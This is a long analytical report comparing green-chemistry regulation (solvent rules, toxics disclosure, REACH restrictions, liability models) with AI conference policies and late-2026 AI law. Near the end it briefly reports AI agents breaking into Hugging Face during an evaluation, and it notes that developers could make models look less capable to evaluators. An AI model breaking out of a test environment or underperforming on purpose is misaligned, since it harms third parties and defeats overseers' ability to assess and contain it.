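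One reader of the blog objected that it was unscientific for a journal to dictate solvents, and asked why the rule left out equally dangerous reagents and metals. The second point is fair, but a reviewer can quickly see whether a paper uses benzene, and that is much harder to dispute than whether the work is "green".

Nobody seems to have isolated the rule's effect, although several surveys come close. *Chlorinated Solvents* (Jordan, Stoy and Sneddon, 2020) compared solvent use in 2019 across journals.

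| Share of all solvent use, 2019 | OPRD | *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* |
|---|---|---|
| All chlorinated solvents | about 10 percent | 18 percent |
| Dichloromethane | 8.6 percent | 16.6 percent |
| Chloroform | 1.6 percent | 0.2 percent |

OPRD looks better overall, but chloroform, which the rule names, was eight times as common there as in the medicinal journal. This does not prove that the rule failed, because authors may have justified each use, and chloroform might have been more common without the rule. The gap in dichloromethane use is not evidence that the rule worked, because OPRD's authors come from process chemistry departments, many of which have their own policies against chlorinated solvents.

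Comparing OPRD with its own past is more promising. A survey of its papers from 1997 to 2012 provides a baseline ending just as the rule begins. However, Jordan, Stoy and Sneddon note that chloroform use was already declining in those years. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Survey of Solvent Use* adds that diethyl ether and dioxane had disappeared from work on more than 100 kilograms. Chemists were therefore giving up some bad solvents before any editor required it. In the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*, where OPRD's rule did not apply, carbon tetrachloride also fell from 0.2 to 0.01 percent of solvent use between 2009 and 2019.

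Sherwood found dichloromethane in 32 percent of OPRD papers from early 2025, compared with an average of 38 percent in the older survey. The newer figure is based on only 79 papers, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points and the fall could be chance. The rule's examples also do not mention dichloromethane. A fair test would count chloroform and benzene in the same way, year by year, but no published survey does this.

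### The NeurIPS impact statement

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. In 2020 the largest, NeurIPS, tried requiring every author to add a statement on the "broader impact" of the work, covering its ethical aspects and its good and bad consequences for society. Authors who thought this did not apply to them could say so. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, but the organisers promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement.

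*AI Ethics Statements* (2022), by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, collected the statements from all the accepted papers. Some authors wrote several careful paragraphs, while others used a sentence or two to say that their work was theoretical. Authors generally discussed benefits more readily than harms. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, examined a sample closely and found that the statements varied widely in how specific they were. Authors brought up privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, sometimes in terms that could have fitted many other papers.

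Authors had good reason to be vague. A frank account of how criminals could use a method might alarm a reviewer, while a bland one carried no risk. Many also lacked the knowledge to do better, much as organic chemists lack training in toxicology. Someone who proves a theorem about optimisation has no special insight into how it will affect the labour market. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

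NeurIPS dropped the separate section in 2021 and moved the question into a checklist, alongside questions on limitations, reproducibility and research on human subjects. Specific questions give authors more guidance than a blank section, but they also make it easier to tick a box without thinking.

### What the main conferences ask for now

NeurIPS has kept the checklist and made its formal requirements stricter. By 2025, it rejected papers without review if they left the checklist out, though authors could answer "no" to a question if they explained why. One question is about the safeguards for models or datasets with a high risk of misuse. The guidance suggests adding usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. Authors do not have to consider whether they could have built a less hazardous model.

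ICML, another of the three leading conferences, has required an impact statement since 2024. Its template includes a ready-made statement for authors with nothing particular to report. This statement says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many possible consequences, none of which needs highlighting. Authors could attach it to almost any paper, so counting the ICML papers with impact statements would reveal very little about how many authors had thought about harm.

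ICLR, the third, encourages but does not require an ethics statement for its 2026 meeting, though authors must agree to a code of ethics. They must also disclose heavy use of a language model or risk rejection.

A different request at NeurIPS had a clearer result. In 2019 the organisers asked for, but did not require, the release of code with accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. Releasing code was already becoming more common, so the policy can't explain the whole increase. But the request was for one specific thing, which authors knew how to provide and anyone could check.

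Checking authors' checklist answers can also improve them. In 2024 NeurIPS let authors run their papers through a language model that compared their answers with the text. Goldberg and colleagues, who ran the trial, report that it covered 234 papers and that about 70 percent of the authors surveyed intended to revise their paper or answers in response. The volunteers were probably more conscientious than most authors. The researchers also found that authors could raise their scores by inventing justifications, so human reviewers would still have to check the important answers.

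### Laboratories that don't need a conference

An academic chemist who cannot publish has little to show for the work, but a leading AI company can put a paper on its own website and reach everybody in the field the same day, as Anthropic did with *Teaching Claude Why*. It can also publish very little. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. No conference could have made OpenAI disclose them, because OpenAI did not need a conference's approval. Chemical companies can also keep their processes secret, but much of the research they build on still passes through journals.

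Conferences therefore have little direct influence over how companies train frontier models. They have more influence over the methods and benchmarks that academics produce and companies later adopt. Company researchers also still want conference papers for their own reputations. Organisers could use this to improve how the field measures safety. For example, they could reject a paper introducing a safety benchmark unless it reports how closely the benchmark's scores follow general capability and what score a useless system would get. Both calculations take few resources, and authors can still do them after the main experiments are over. A rule about pretraining data would come too late, because nobody will retrain a large model to get a paper accepted.

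### Finding out whether a rule works

The evidence tentatively favours making narrow requests that a reviewer can check, and rejecting papers that ignore them. This preference rests on the increase in shared code and the weakness of open-ended statements, because the solvent rule, the best example of such rejection in chemistry, has never been properly tested.

To provide one, a journal would have to keep records that editors usually discard, because published papers show only what was accepted. Editors would need to record what authors first submitted, which papers they rejected or sent back because of the rule, and whether the authors then changed the experiment or only the text. They should also follow rejected papers to other journals, because a chloroform reaction published elsewhere has not been replaced. The count should start several years before the rule, include solvents the rule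 does not cover, and be compared with the same count at a similar journal without the rule.

A large conference could run an even better test, because it receives thousands of papers at once. It could randomly assign a new requirement to half of its subject areas, announce this a year ahead so that authors have time to change their plans, and compare the research submitted to the two halves.

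## Using disclosure, restrictions and liability

The law applies even to companies that don't need a journal's approval. Governments have made chemical companies disclose how much they pollute, plan how to use fewer toxic substances and stop using particular chemicals. They have also issued guidance on designing safer chemicals, and courts can make companies pay for harm they cause. These measures have reduced pollution more reliably than they have changed what companies design.

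### Publishing the numbers

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. Factories with at least ten full-time employees had to report their annual releases of any listed chemical they handled above a set amount, and EPA put the figures in a public database. The law did not limit the releases. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), neither EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in the requirement, which seemed weak compared with enforceable limits.

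In 1985, Congressman Henry Waxman estimated that industry put 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies dismissed the figure as paranoia. Their own first reports added up to 2.7 billion pounds. Executives had to sign off on the reports, and many saw their company's national total for the first time. Campaigners and journalists turned the data into lists of top polluters. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases fell by 46 percent.

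Most of this fall came early, with 37 percent in the first five years and 10 percent in the next five. Executives wanted to be off the next list, so they preferred quick changes, such as new cleaning procedures and simple chemical swaps. A company could replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, however toxic. Some reductions happened only on paper, for instance when a factory reclassified its recycling as part of the production process. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reported waste reductions between 1991 and 1994 to changes on paper.

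The TRI also measured releases in pounds, without adjusting for toxicity, so it gave companies no particular reason to cut carcinogens faster than other chemicals. In the late 1990s, companies still cut releases of known or suspected carcinogens by 16 percent, compared with 7 percent for other releases.

Congress tried to direct attention to the source of the waste with the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. From July 1992, each site in the TRI also had to report what it had done about source reduction and recycling for every listed chemical, but it did not have to do any source reduction. Grayson (1992), in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*, explained that companies were wary because the Act added paperwork for the businesses whose help EPA wanted, and because they had no assurance that spending on prevention now would spare them from stricter rules later.

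In 1999 only about 23 percent of manufacturing sites reported any source reduction. Factories produced 5 percent more toxic waste that year than in 1991. Manufacturing output had grown by 48 percent, so waste per unit of output fell by roughly 29 percent. Over the same years releases fell by 28 percent, while recycling rose by 12 percent and treatment by 24 percent. Companies were mostly handling their waste better, which reduces exposure.

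### Did the programmes cause the reductions?

Every large factory in the country came under the TRI at once, so researchers can't compare them with similar factories that weren't covered. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, cite two studies that found strong effects of disclosure and two that found little or none. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, suggests that researchers have underestimated the effect of conventional pollution rules. Such rules also make the effect of EPA's 33/50 programme hard to isolate. The programme asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995, and they did so a year early, but the Clean Air Act also regulated all 17.

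State prevention programmes make a better test because states adopted them in different years. Some programmes offered free technical advice, training or grants, while others charged fees for filing reports or fined companies that didn't file. Bui and Kapon followed nearly 6,500 factories for 16 years and found that these programmes cut the average factory's releases by 11 to 15 percent. The benefits also spread to factories in other states, mainly through links within an industry rather than physical proximity. This makes sense if the programmes worked by teaching better methods, since a paint maker can learn from another paint maker across the country.

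An earlier draft, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011), also credited the federal Pollution Prevention Act with cutting releases by 65 to 76 percent. That figure isn't credible, because the Act applied everywhere from 1990 and the estimate therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed for American factories at about that time. The later draft does not list it among its findings. The earlier draft found that releases fell by about 24 percent in states that adopted programmes before 1990 and by about 5 percent in states that adopted them later, though the smaller fall could be due to chance.

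All these studies rely on numbers that companies report about themselves. Bui found that filing fees raised reported releases, probably because companies that expected more scrutiny reported more cautiously. Fines for not reporting reduced releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Disclosure rules work better when someone can check what companies report.

### Making companies write a plan

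Massachusetts went further with its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989. Companies that use large amounts of listed chemicals must report how much they use, as well as how much they release, and pay an annual fee. Every two years they must also write a plan that identifies ways to use and waste less of each chemical and works out which would save money. A state-certified planner must approve the plan, but the company doesn't have to submit it to the state or carry it out. The fees fund confidential technical advice and an institute at the University of Massachusetts Lowell that trains planners and tests safer cleaning products.

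The planning requirement is clever because it makes a company pay someone to look for savings it may have overlooked. The plan is private and not binding, so the company loses nothing by being frank about what it could change.

The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Toxics Use Reduction Information Release* (2026) reports progress since 2007 for a consistent set of industries and chemicals. It also gives figures adjusted for a reported 63 percent rise in production, because factories use more chemicals when they make more goods.

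| Change from 2007 to 2024 | Actual | Adjusted for production |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals used | −53 percent | −71 percent |
| Toxic waste generated | −33 percent | −59 percent |
| Toxic chemicals shipped in products | −16 percent | −49 percent |
| Released on site | −74 percent | −84 percent |
| Sent elsewhere as waste | +6 percent | −35 percent |

Much of the fall in chemical use came from one closure rather than from safety by design. Styrolution, a plastics maker, accounted for more than a quarter of the use in 2007 and stopped operating in the state in 2014. Excluding Styrolution, actual use fell by less than 37 percent.

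Adjusting for production does not solve this problem, because each factory compares its output with the year before, and a closed factory no longer files a report. Between 2013 and 2015, chemical use fell 35 percent but the production index fell only 10 percent, so the adjusted figures appear to count much of the closure as progress. Those two years account for 29 percent of the adjusted decline in use since 2007.

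Waste is a better guide. It barely changed when Styrolution left, so its fall of a third by 2024 must have other causes, which may include further closures. Of the 26 sites that stopped reporting in 2024, nine had closed and 13 had dropped below the reporting thresholds, which could mean either safer processes or less business.

The Massachusetts figures alone cannot separate the law's effect from that of the decline of local industry, but a comparison between states can help. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) studied about 31,000 US factories, including those in 14 states that had adopted compulsory planning or similar rules. Factories under these rules reduced their releases more than others and were more likely to undertake source reduction. The source reduction finding matters more for redesign, and it is the best evidence that making companies look for safer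 methods leads some of them to adopt one.

### How exposure rules can discourage redesign

Suppose a factory must meet a new limit on a toxic gas. It could install a filter for $5 million and run it for $500,000 a year, or spend $8 million on a new process that never makes the gas. Over ten years the filter would cost $10 million, so the new process is cheaper. But if the limit takes effect next year and the new process needs three years of development, the company has to buy the filter. After that, changing the process would still cost $8 million but would save only $5 million in running costs over the decade, so the rule that protected the neighbours has also made redesign a bad investment for that period.

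Rules that require particular equipment make this worse, because a company that removes the hazard may still have to install the equipment or spend years arguing for an exception. Bui and Kapon found that technical advice reduced releases only of substances that conventional standards did not cover. Companies may have already committed their money to the required equipment, or they may have already made the easy reductions to comply with conventional rules.

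Strict exposure rules can also encourage companies to remove a hazard instead of controlling it, if the rules give them enough time and stop applying once the hazard is gone. Advocates of green chemistry offered industry these terms in the 1990s. Regulators can preserve them by announcing limits early and specifying the result required, not the equipment, so that a company that has eliminated a hazardous gas doesn't have to install a filter for it.

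### Restricting one substance at a time

The European Union relies more on restriction. Its REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), in force since 2007, requires companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year to register it and supply safety data. Regulators can add a substance to a public list of candidates for stricter control if, for example, it causes cancer. Suppliers can still sell a listed substance, but they must tell business customers when a product contains more than a small amount of it. The EU may then set a date after which using the substance requires permission, or restrict particular uses directly.

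In surveys for EU authorities, companies have named these lists and the prospect of a ban among their main reasons for replacing a substance. This is weak evidence, because a survey can't show what the companies would have done otherwise. Restrictions on bisphenol A provide stronger evidence. Manufacturers used this chemical, which can interfere with hormones, to develop the print on till receipts. An EU restriction on its use in receipt paper took effect in January 2020. The European Chemicals Agency reported that sales of paper made with a close relative, bisphenol S, more than doubled between 2018 and 2019. The restriction had clearly prompted substitution, but in 2023 the agency put bisphenol S on the candidate list too, partly because it also interferes with hormones.

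This is a regrettable substitution, and it was predictable. Bisphenol A has two identical rings joined by a short bridge, and bisphenol S has the same rings with a different bridge. Manufacturers want a replacement that works in the same machines, and the most likely candidate is a molecule of nearly the same shape. But that shape also helps the molecule mimic a hormone. Manufacturers have also used bisphenol B, which differs from bisphenol A by a single carbon group, in baby bottles and food packaging despite evidence of similar health concerns, according to Guinée and Vijver.

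Companies replaced PFOA, one of the long-lasting "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, with GenX, which has similar toxic effects and moves more easily through the environment. Newer refrigerants do much less damage to the climate than the ones they replaced but can catch fire. That change may still be worthwhile because engineers know how to manage the fire risk. Replacing bisphenol A with bisphenol S brought very little benefit.

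One remedy is to restrict a whole class of substances. The EU's 2024 ban on bisphenol A in materials that touch food also covers other bisphenols that the EU has classified as hazardous. In 2023, five European countries proposed a broader restriction that would cover more than 10,000 PFAS together, with exemptions and delays for uses that lack alternatives. EU committees were still assessing the proposal in 2026.

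Restricting a whole class of chemicals removes the incentive to switch to a closely related chemical that isn't regulated. It also restricts some substances that do little harm or that people badly need, such as the many new refrigerants that count as PFAS. Companies then have reason to seek exemptions instead of looking for something better. A class restriction makes most sense when the same feature makes the chemicals useful and dangerous, because small changes to the molecule are then unlikely to make it safer without making it less useful.

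### Guidance without enough data

The EU's voluntary framework for "safe and sustainable by design" chemicals and materials, which the European Commission recommended in 2022, is meant to prevent bad substitutes from reaching the market. Developers start with design principles much like those of green chemistry. They then assess the substance's hazards, the risks in making and using it, and its environmental effects over its whole life. Under the original version, a substance with the most serious hazards could not qualify, however well a company controlled exposure to it.

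Companies found it hard to do a full assessment of a product that existed only in the laboratory. In 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre prepared a revision that adds a stage for deciding what to assess and allows simpler assessments early on. This should make the framework easier to use while designers can still change the molecule.

Guinée and Vijver support the framework but object that researchers keep improving its methods while the safety data remain poor. They report that regulators made at most 4,400 decisions on 15,000 submissions under REACH between 2009 and 2024. Since 1979, the US EPA has formally evaluated at most 38 of the roughly 86,000 existing chemicals on its register. A chemist who follows every step of the framework may therefore still have to guess whether a proposed replacement is toxic.

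Their solution starts with screening every chemical, new or existing, for toxicity and for how long it lasts in the environment. Companies would then supply a minimum set of data on the remaining substances, while governments would interpret the data and monitor the environment. Researchers would use AI to estimate missing values only after these steps, because a model trained on bad data would spread the errors. The order is sensible, though the screening alone would be an enormous job.

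It isn't obvious who should pay for such work. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025), in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, model a company that can investigate its product's harms early, using resources it would otherwise spend on innovation, and a regulator that can investigate later. In their model, making the company investigate is not always efficient, and in some cases the regulator should do all of the investigating. But if the regulator waits until a product is on sale, changing the design will cost more than it would have earlier.

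### Paying for harm afterwards

A regulator could also let people try a technology and make them pay if it causes harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares this with banning the use of a harmful technology, banning research on it, and taxing its use.

In Gans's model, industries choose between two technologies, A and B. Some industries suit A better and others suit B. Each successful round of research adds an amount Δ to a technology's value. Either one may turn out to cause harm worth δ, and people discover this only by using it. The main case assumes that:

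Δ ≤ δ ≤ 2Δ

A harmful technology is therefore worth using only after two successful rounds of research. If each round adds 10 and the harm is 15, society loses 5 by using the technology after one round and gains 5 by using it after two. A ban imposed after the first round prevents the second round.

Suppose A has proved harmful, while B is new and has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. Further research then raises the value of A to 20 and that of B to 10. In the industries best suited to each, A is worth 20 − 15 = 5 after allowing for its harm, and B is worth 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 5.5 on average. Gans's assumptions then give these results:

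| Policy | Expected payment by users of B | Share of industries using A | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using A | 0 | 0 percent | 2.75 |
| Tax on A's known harm | 0 | 33 percent | 3.83 |
| Liability for any harm | 3 | 42 percent | 3.92 |
| Best possible result | 4.5 | 48 percent | 3.94 |

The tax falls only on the known harm, so too many industries switch to B, which may also be harmful. Manufacturers did the same when they replaced bisphenol A with a related chemical that nobody had restricted yet. Liability reduces this error because users of B also have to consider what they might owe. They expect to pay 3 rather than 4.5 because the model caps the penalty at the technology's value, which is 10 here. Most of the improvement in this example comes from allowing A at all, and liability improves only slightly on the tax.

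Gans finds that liability does at least as well as a tax, that a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and that a ban on research comes last. A research ban lets people keep using the harmful early version while stopping anyone from improving it.

The ranking depends on the harm being moderate. If the harm were 25, A would not be worth using even at a value of 20. But its users could lose no more than the 20 they gained, so the penalty would not reliably deter them and a ban would be better. The model also assumes that courts can establish who caused the harm and how large it was, that both makers and users pay, and that society can learn from the harm and carry on. Gans notes that even applying liability this way is optimistic. If researchers can discover harms in the laboratory, the case for caution before release is stronger.

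Liability suits AI harms such as faulty financial advice or defamation by a chatbot, where the damage is limited and somebody can sue. It is a very poor remedy for an engineered pandemic, because no company could cover the damage and many of those owed compensation would be dead.

Liability can also push companies out of a market instead of towards safer designs. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* discusses two cases from medicine. After hospitals exposed patients to too much radiation from CT scanners, manufacturers developed ways to limit the dose. But when makers of medical implants went out of business and injured patients sued the suppliers of their materials, large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and innovation in implants declined. Unlike the scanner makers, who could fix the product they were liable for, the suppliers earned little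 from implants and had no control over their design.

### The AI rules of late 2026

AI law already includes versions of most of these rules. The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the federal government early access to new models.

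| Kind of rule | AI example | What developers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53, EU AI Act | Publish a report with each new frontier model (SB 53) or a summary of training data (EU), and report serious incidents |
| Planning | SB 53, EU code of practice | Write a framework for managing severe risks and follow it |
| Restriction | EU AI Act, US export controls | Avoid banned uses such as social scoring, or withdraw a model when ordered to |
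| Design guidance | EU code of practice | Choose suitable protections, which may include filtering training data |
| Early access | US voluntary framework | Let the government examine a model up to 30 days before release |
| Liability | California's suit against OpenAI | Defend their safeguards in court |

The disclosure rules share the TRI's problem with thresholds. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Kaplan has since written that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, so it should cover more of these models. Any fixed number will go out of date as training becomes more efficient, much as a list of chemicals goes out of date when companies switch to unlisted ones.

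SB 53's planning rule is stricter than the Massachusetts one, but this may make the plans less useful. A large developer has to publish its framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the developer doesn't follow it, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise little. Massachusetts companies can write down ambitious ideas because nobody will hold them to the plan. AI regulators could combine the two approaches, with a short, binding public commitment and a confidential, nonbinding study of safer designs.

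Restrictions have had the most immediate effect. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. AI developers can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen, whereas chemists can design around REACH because they can read its lists.

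Early access could still reduce harm by giving defenders time to prepare. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that uses a new AI system to find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker can use the same system. The bank's liability determines how hard it works during this period. The bank should face at least as much liability when its head start is longer, because it has more time to make repairs before the attacker gains access. Such a policy would not change the AI system itself.

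### Does any of them reward a safer design?

The EU code of practice comes closest. Its examples of suitable protections include filtering training data and methods that give mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour, alongside output filters, training a model to refuse, and releasing it in stages. A developer can choose whichever reduces the risk to an acceptable level. That is better than requiring one kind of filter, but it doesn't reward developers more for removing the hazard. A company that already runs output filters will usually find it cheaper to improve them than to rebuild its training data.

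The code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. For example, the developer may not need outside evaluators to test the new model for a given risk. To qualify, the new model must do no better than the earlier one on tests relevant to that risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. A model trained without knowledge of dangerous pathogens could meet this condition for biological risks while improving at everything else. This rewards less hazardous design, but only slightly, since outside testing costs very little compared with training a frontier model.

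SB 53 offers nothing similar. A developer that removes a hazard must publish the same kinds of report as one that puts a filter around it. The developer that removes the hazard could describe its safer design in the report and hope that customers care, but the TRI's record suggests that publicity mostly encourages changes that look good by the next report.

California is testing liability through a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A victory for the state would most directly encourage companies to contain their tests better, which is an added safeguard.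 Because the break-in happened before any release, a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

Lawsuits could also influence design. In California product liability cases, a company may have to show that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, and the court can consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. Courts have not settled how far this test applies to AI models. In the EU, a revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If judges accept filtered training data as a feasible alternative, developers will have a financial reason to use it even where no regulator requires it.

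Regulators can act without waiting for the courts. They could shorten the wait before release for any model that an independent evaluator finds incapable of a specified kind of serious harm, even with search tools attached and its refusals removed. An AI company would probably value a few weeks' head start over competitors more than relief from paperwork. As with a limit on perplexity, companies would have a reason to make a model look less able than it is, so the evaluator would have to guard against that.

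## Getting companies to adopt safer designs

A law can make a safer design more attractive, but a company still has to choose it. Chemical companies often keep an older process after a safer one becomes available, and this can be reasonable from the company's point of view.

### Why safer processes go unused

Matus and colleagues describe a contract manufacturer that made even small batches of drug ingredients in large reactors, which wasted a lot of solvent. A cleaner process would have been easy to introduce if the company had not already owned the reactors. As it was, the old process only had to cover its running costs, while a new one would also have had to cover the price of new equipment. Closing an old plant can also mean paying to clean up contaminated land, which the owner can put off by keeping the plant open.

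A company that changes how it makes a drug already on sale may need new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, even if the new process is safer. Pfizer's savings on sertraline were large enough to pay for getting approval. A company that expects to save only a little on waste, or can't tell how much it will save, may keep its old process.

Even a profitable change can fail if one department pays for it and another benefits. If a new process cost one factory $1 million and saved another division $3 million, the company would gain $2 million, but the factory's manager would report worse results and have good reason to object. A greener product can also take sales from an older one made in another part of the company. Supporters then need someone senior enough to overrule the colleagues who object.

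Some companies lack the expertise or information to design safer products. When the German company BASF began developing plastics from plant material, its polymer scientists had no experience with such ingredients, so it partnered with a biotechnology start-up. Nike tried to score its products for sustainability, but some suppliers did not know or would not say which chemicals they used. Universities have been slow to teach green chemistry, and according to Martinez et al. (2025), some chemists in industry may have had no access to training in it at any point in their education.

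A customer's rules can also work against a better design. In 1999 the carpet maker Shaw introduced tiles that it could recycle into new tiles. But the US government gave preference to products that already contained recycled material. The first tiles were made from new material, so Shaw was at a disadvantage in bidding for government contracts.

### What ten interviews can show

Matus and colleagues' ten interviewees raised six kinds of barrier, which the later workshop refined.

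| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Culture, including awareness, attitudes and teaching | 9 |
| Organisation within companies, and between companies and universities | 6 |
| Unclear definitions and measures | 6 |
| Cost, incentives and markets | 5 |
| Regulation | 5 |
| Technical problems and missing expertise | 5 |

The order means very little, because the counts for cost and organisation differ by only one person. Even if the ten had been a random sample of a large group, a count of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. The interviews were also fairly free conversations, so someone who never mentioned cost may still have thought it important.

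A bigger problem is that all ten worked in green chemistry, and the researchers acknowledge that the group does not represent the industry. People who have spent years promoting an idea may well blame its slow progress on other people's attitudes. The researchers did not seek out managers who had considered and rejected a greener process, and those managers might have talked more about the price.

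Interviews with ten well-informed people are still enough to establish that a barrier exists. The interviewees hardly disagreed about which barriers belonged on the list, and the company examples make the list believable. But funders and regulators can't use the study to decide which barrier to tackle first.

### What customers will pay for

In interviews, people who buy and sell chemicals most often cited the combination of price and performance as a barrier to green chemistry. *Advancing Green Chemistry* (Fennelly and Luftglass, 2015) identified nine barriers, drawing on 49 interviews for the Green Chemistry & Commerce Council, a business network that promotes the field.

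One supplier developed a greener material for a lawn and garden product at a large retailer's request, but the retailer then chose cheaper PVC containing phthalates, softening chemicals that many companies are under pressure to replace. Another interviewee said that retailers' sustainability staff look for safer products, but their purchasing staff then reject them because of the price. Retailers might describe this differently, but the interviewees included only one brand owner or retailer from outside the council's membership, compared with 14 suppliers of green chemistry.

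Buyers also have good reason to worry that a substitute won't work. A maker of tubes for blood replaced a phthalate with a citrate, which seeped out of the plastic and made the glue on the tube clamps fail. A furniture maker stopped using boards made with formaldehyde glue, but the new ones dented under heavy objects. A metal-cleaning business switched to a greener solvent, which took longer to dry and slowed its work. Such problems may appear only after the switch, so a cautious company would rather let a competitor go first.

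The council later commissioned a study of cases in which companies did switch. *Analyzing Success Factors to Accelerate Commercialization of New Technologies That Replace Incumbents* (Tickner and Cattermole, 2022) concludes that the most useful allies were large buyers, environmental campaigners and regulators. It draws on four successful replacements, 28 interviews and examples from elsewhere. The American retailer Lowe's, for instance, was the first to stop selling paint strippers that contained dichloromethane. Home Depot, Walmart and others followed, and then EPA banned their retail sale nationally.

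Safer products sometimes sold despite a higher price. The outdoor retailer REI stocked a CamelBak water bottle free of bisphenol A even though it cost more. But change was slow. Efforts to remove bisphenol A from food cans began in 1999 and picked up speed only in 2012, when a series of regulations came into force.

Tickner and Cattermole chose successful cases, so they can't show how often the same tactics fail. They also didn't examine whether the replacements were safer. This is a serious gap for bisphenol A (BPA), because a manufacturer can label a bottle "BPA-free" whatever chemical it uses instead.

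### How many companies have adopted it?

The Moore Foundation's *Green chemistry in America 2026* (2026) reports a November 2025 poll of 300 people who help their organisations make decisions about research, technology or sustainability. Twenty-seven percent said green chemistry was part of their research and development strategy, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points. The figure was 47 percent at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and 11 percent at smaller ones. The gap is not surprising, because large companies can more easily afford specialists and can spread the cost of a new process over more sales.

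Of the 80 people polled whose organisations had adopted green chemistry, 86 percent said the change had been difficult. They could choose up to three reasons for adopting it, and the most common were worker safety and liability (45 percent), new ways to innovate (44 percent), leaders who thought it was right (40 percent), regulation (39 percent) and lower costs (38 percent). The margin of error for a group this small is about 11 points, which is too large to rank these reasons. The answers do suggest that companies adopt green chemistry for several reasons at once.

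The poll also found that 71 percent were willing to invest in green chemistry or join research partnerships in the next few years. This figure is much less informative, because the pollsters had described green chemistry to respondents as making products "safer, more efficient, and more cost-effective", and agreeing didn't commit them to anything. Only 21 percent of those who were willing gave customer demand as a main reason, which fits the suppliers' complaints about retailers.

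### Awards for projects that already work

EPA tried to encourage companies through public recognition with the Green Chemistry Challenge Awards, which Monsanto and Pfizer have won. According to the American Chemical Society's *The Green Chemistry Challenge Awards*, the scheme has honoured 139 businesses, academic institutions and individuals since 1996. The society credits the winning technologies with eliminating 830 million pounds of hazardous chemicals and solvents. Some companies would have developed these technologies without an award, so the total does not measure what the awards achieved.

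The Green Chemistry Challenge Awards are unlikely to have a large effect on the adoption of safer designs, because they go to projects that are already well advanced and have a business case. *American Chemical Society Accepting Nominations for 2026 Green Chemistry Challenge Awards* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) lists the conditions for entry, which include source reduction and a significant milestone in the past five years. The awards are also for technologies that bring economic benefits.

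The American Chemical Society (2026) named Corteva, an agricultural company, as one of the winners for a fungicide process that removed four steps and the use of precious metals. The drug companies' roundtable had already given Corteva a prize for making the same fungicide. Fewer steps and cheaper catalysts usually save money anyway. Recognition may help the chemists behind a project like this win arguments inside their company, and it gives teachers good examples, but it can do little to get companies to adopt a safer design that loses money.

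EPA no longer runs the awards. It announced the winners in September 2024 (EPA, 2024) and had agreed with the American Chemical Society to co-sponsor the awards through 2029. But the society honoured the 2025 winners, and Bergeson and Hutton reported in October 2025 that it was now running the programme. Companies may value an award less without the endorsement of the agency that regulates many of them. Comparing the number of nominations before and after the change would be a simple way to test this.

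### Rivals that share their tools

The longest-lasting cooperation between companies has been in the pharmaceutical industry. *ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable*, by Briddell and Martínez, dates the roundtable's launch to January 24, 2005, when Pfizer, Lilly and Merck founded it with the American Chemical Society's Green Chemistry Institute. The roundtable opened its membership to suppliers and companies in related industries in 2018 and now has more than 50 members.

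Members can compare their performance through the society, which shares what an American Chemical Society flyer (2014) calls "blinded data". A company can learn that its processes use more material than its competitors' do without learning which competitor does best. Members also produce practical guides, including a solvent selection guide published in 2011 and reagent guides launched in 2014. These partly make up for missing skills, because a chemist who knows little toxicology can look up a solvent instead of assessing it themselves.

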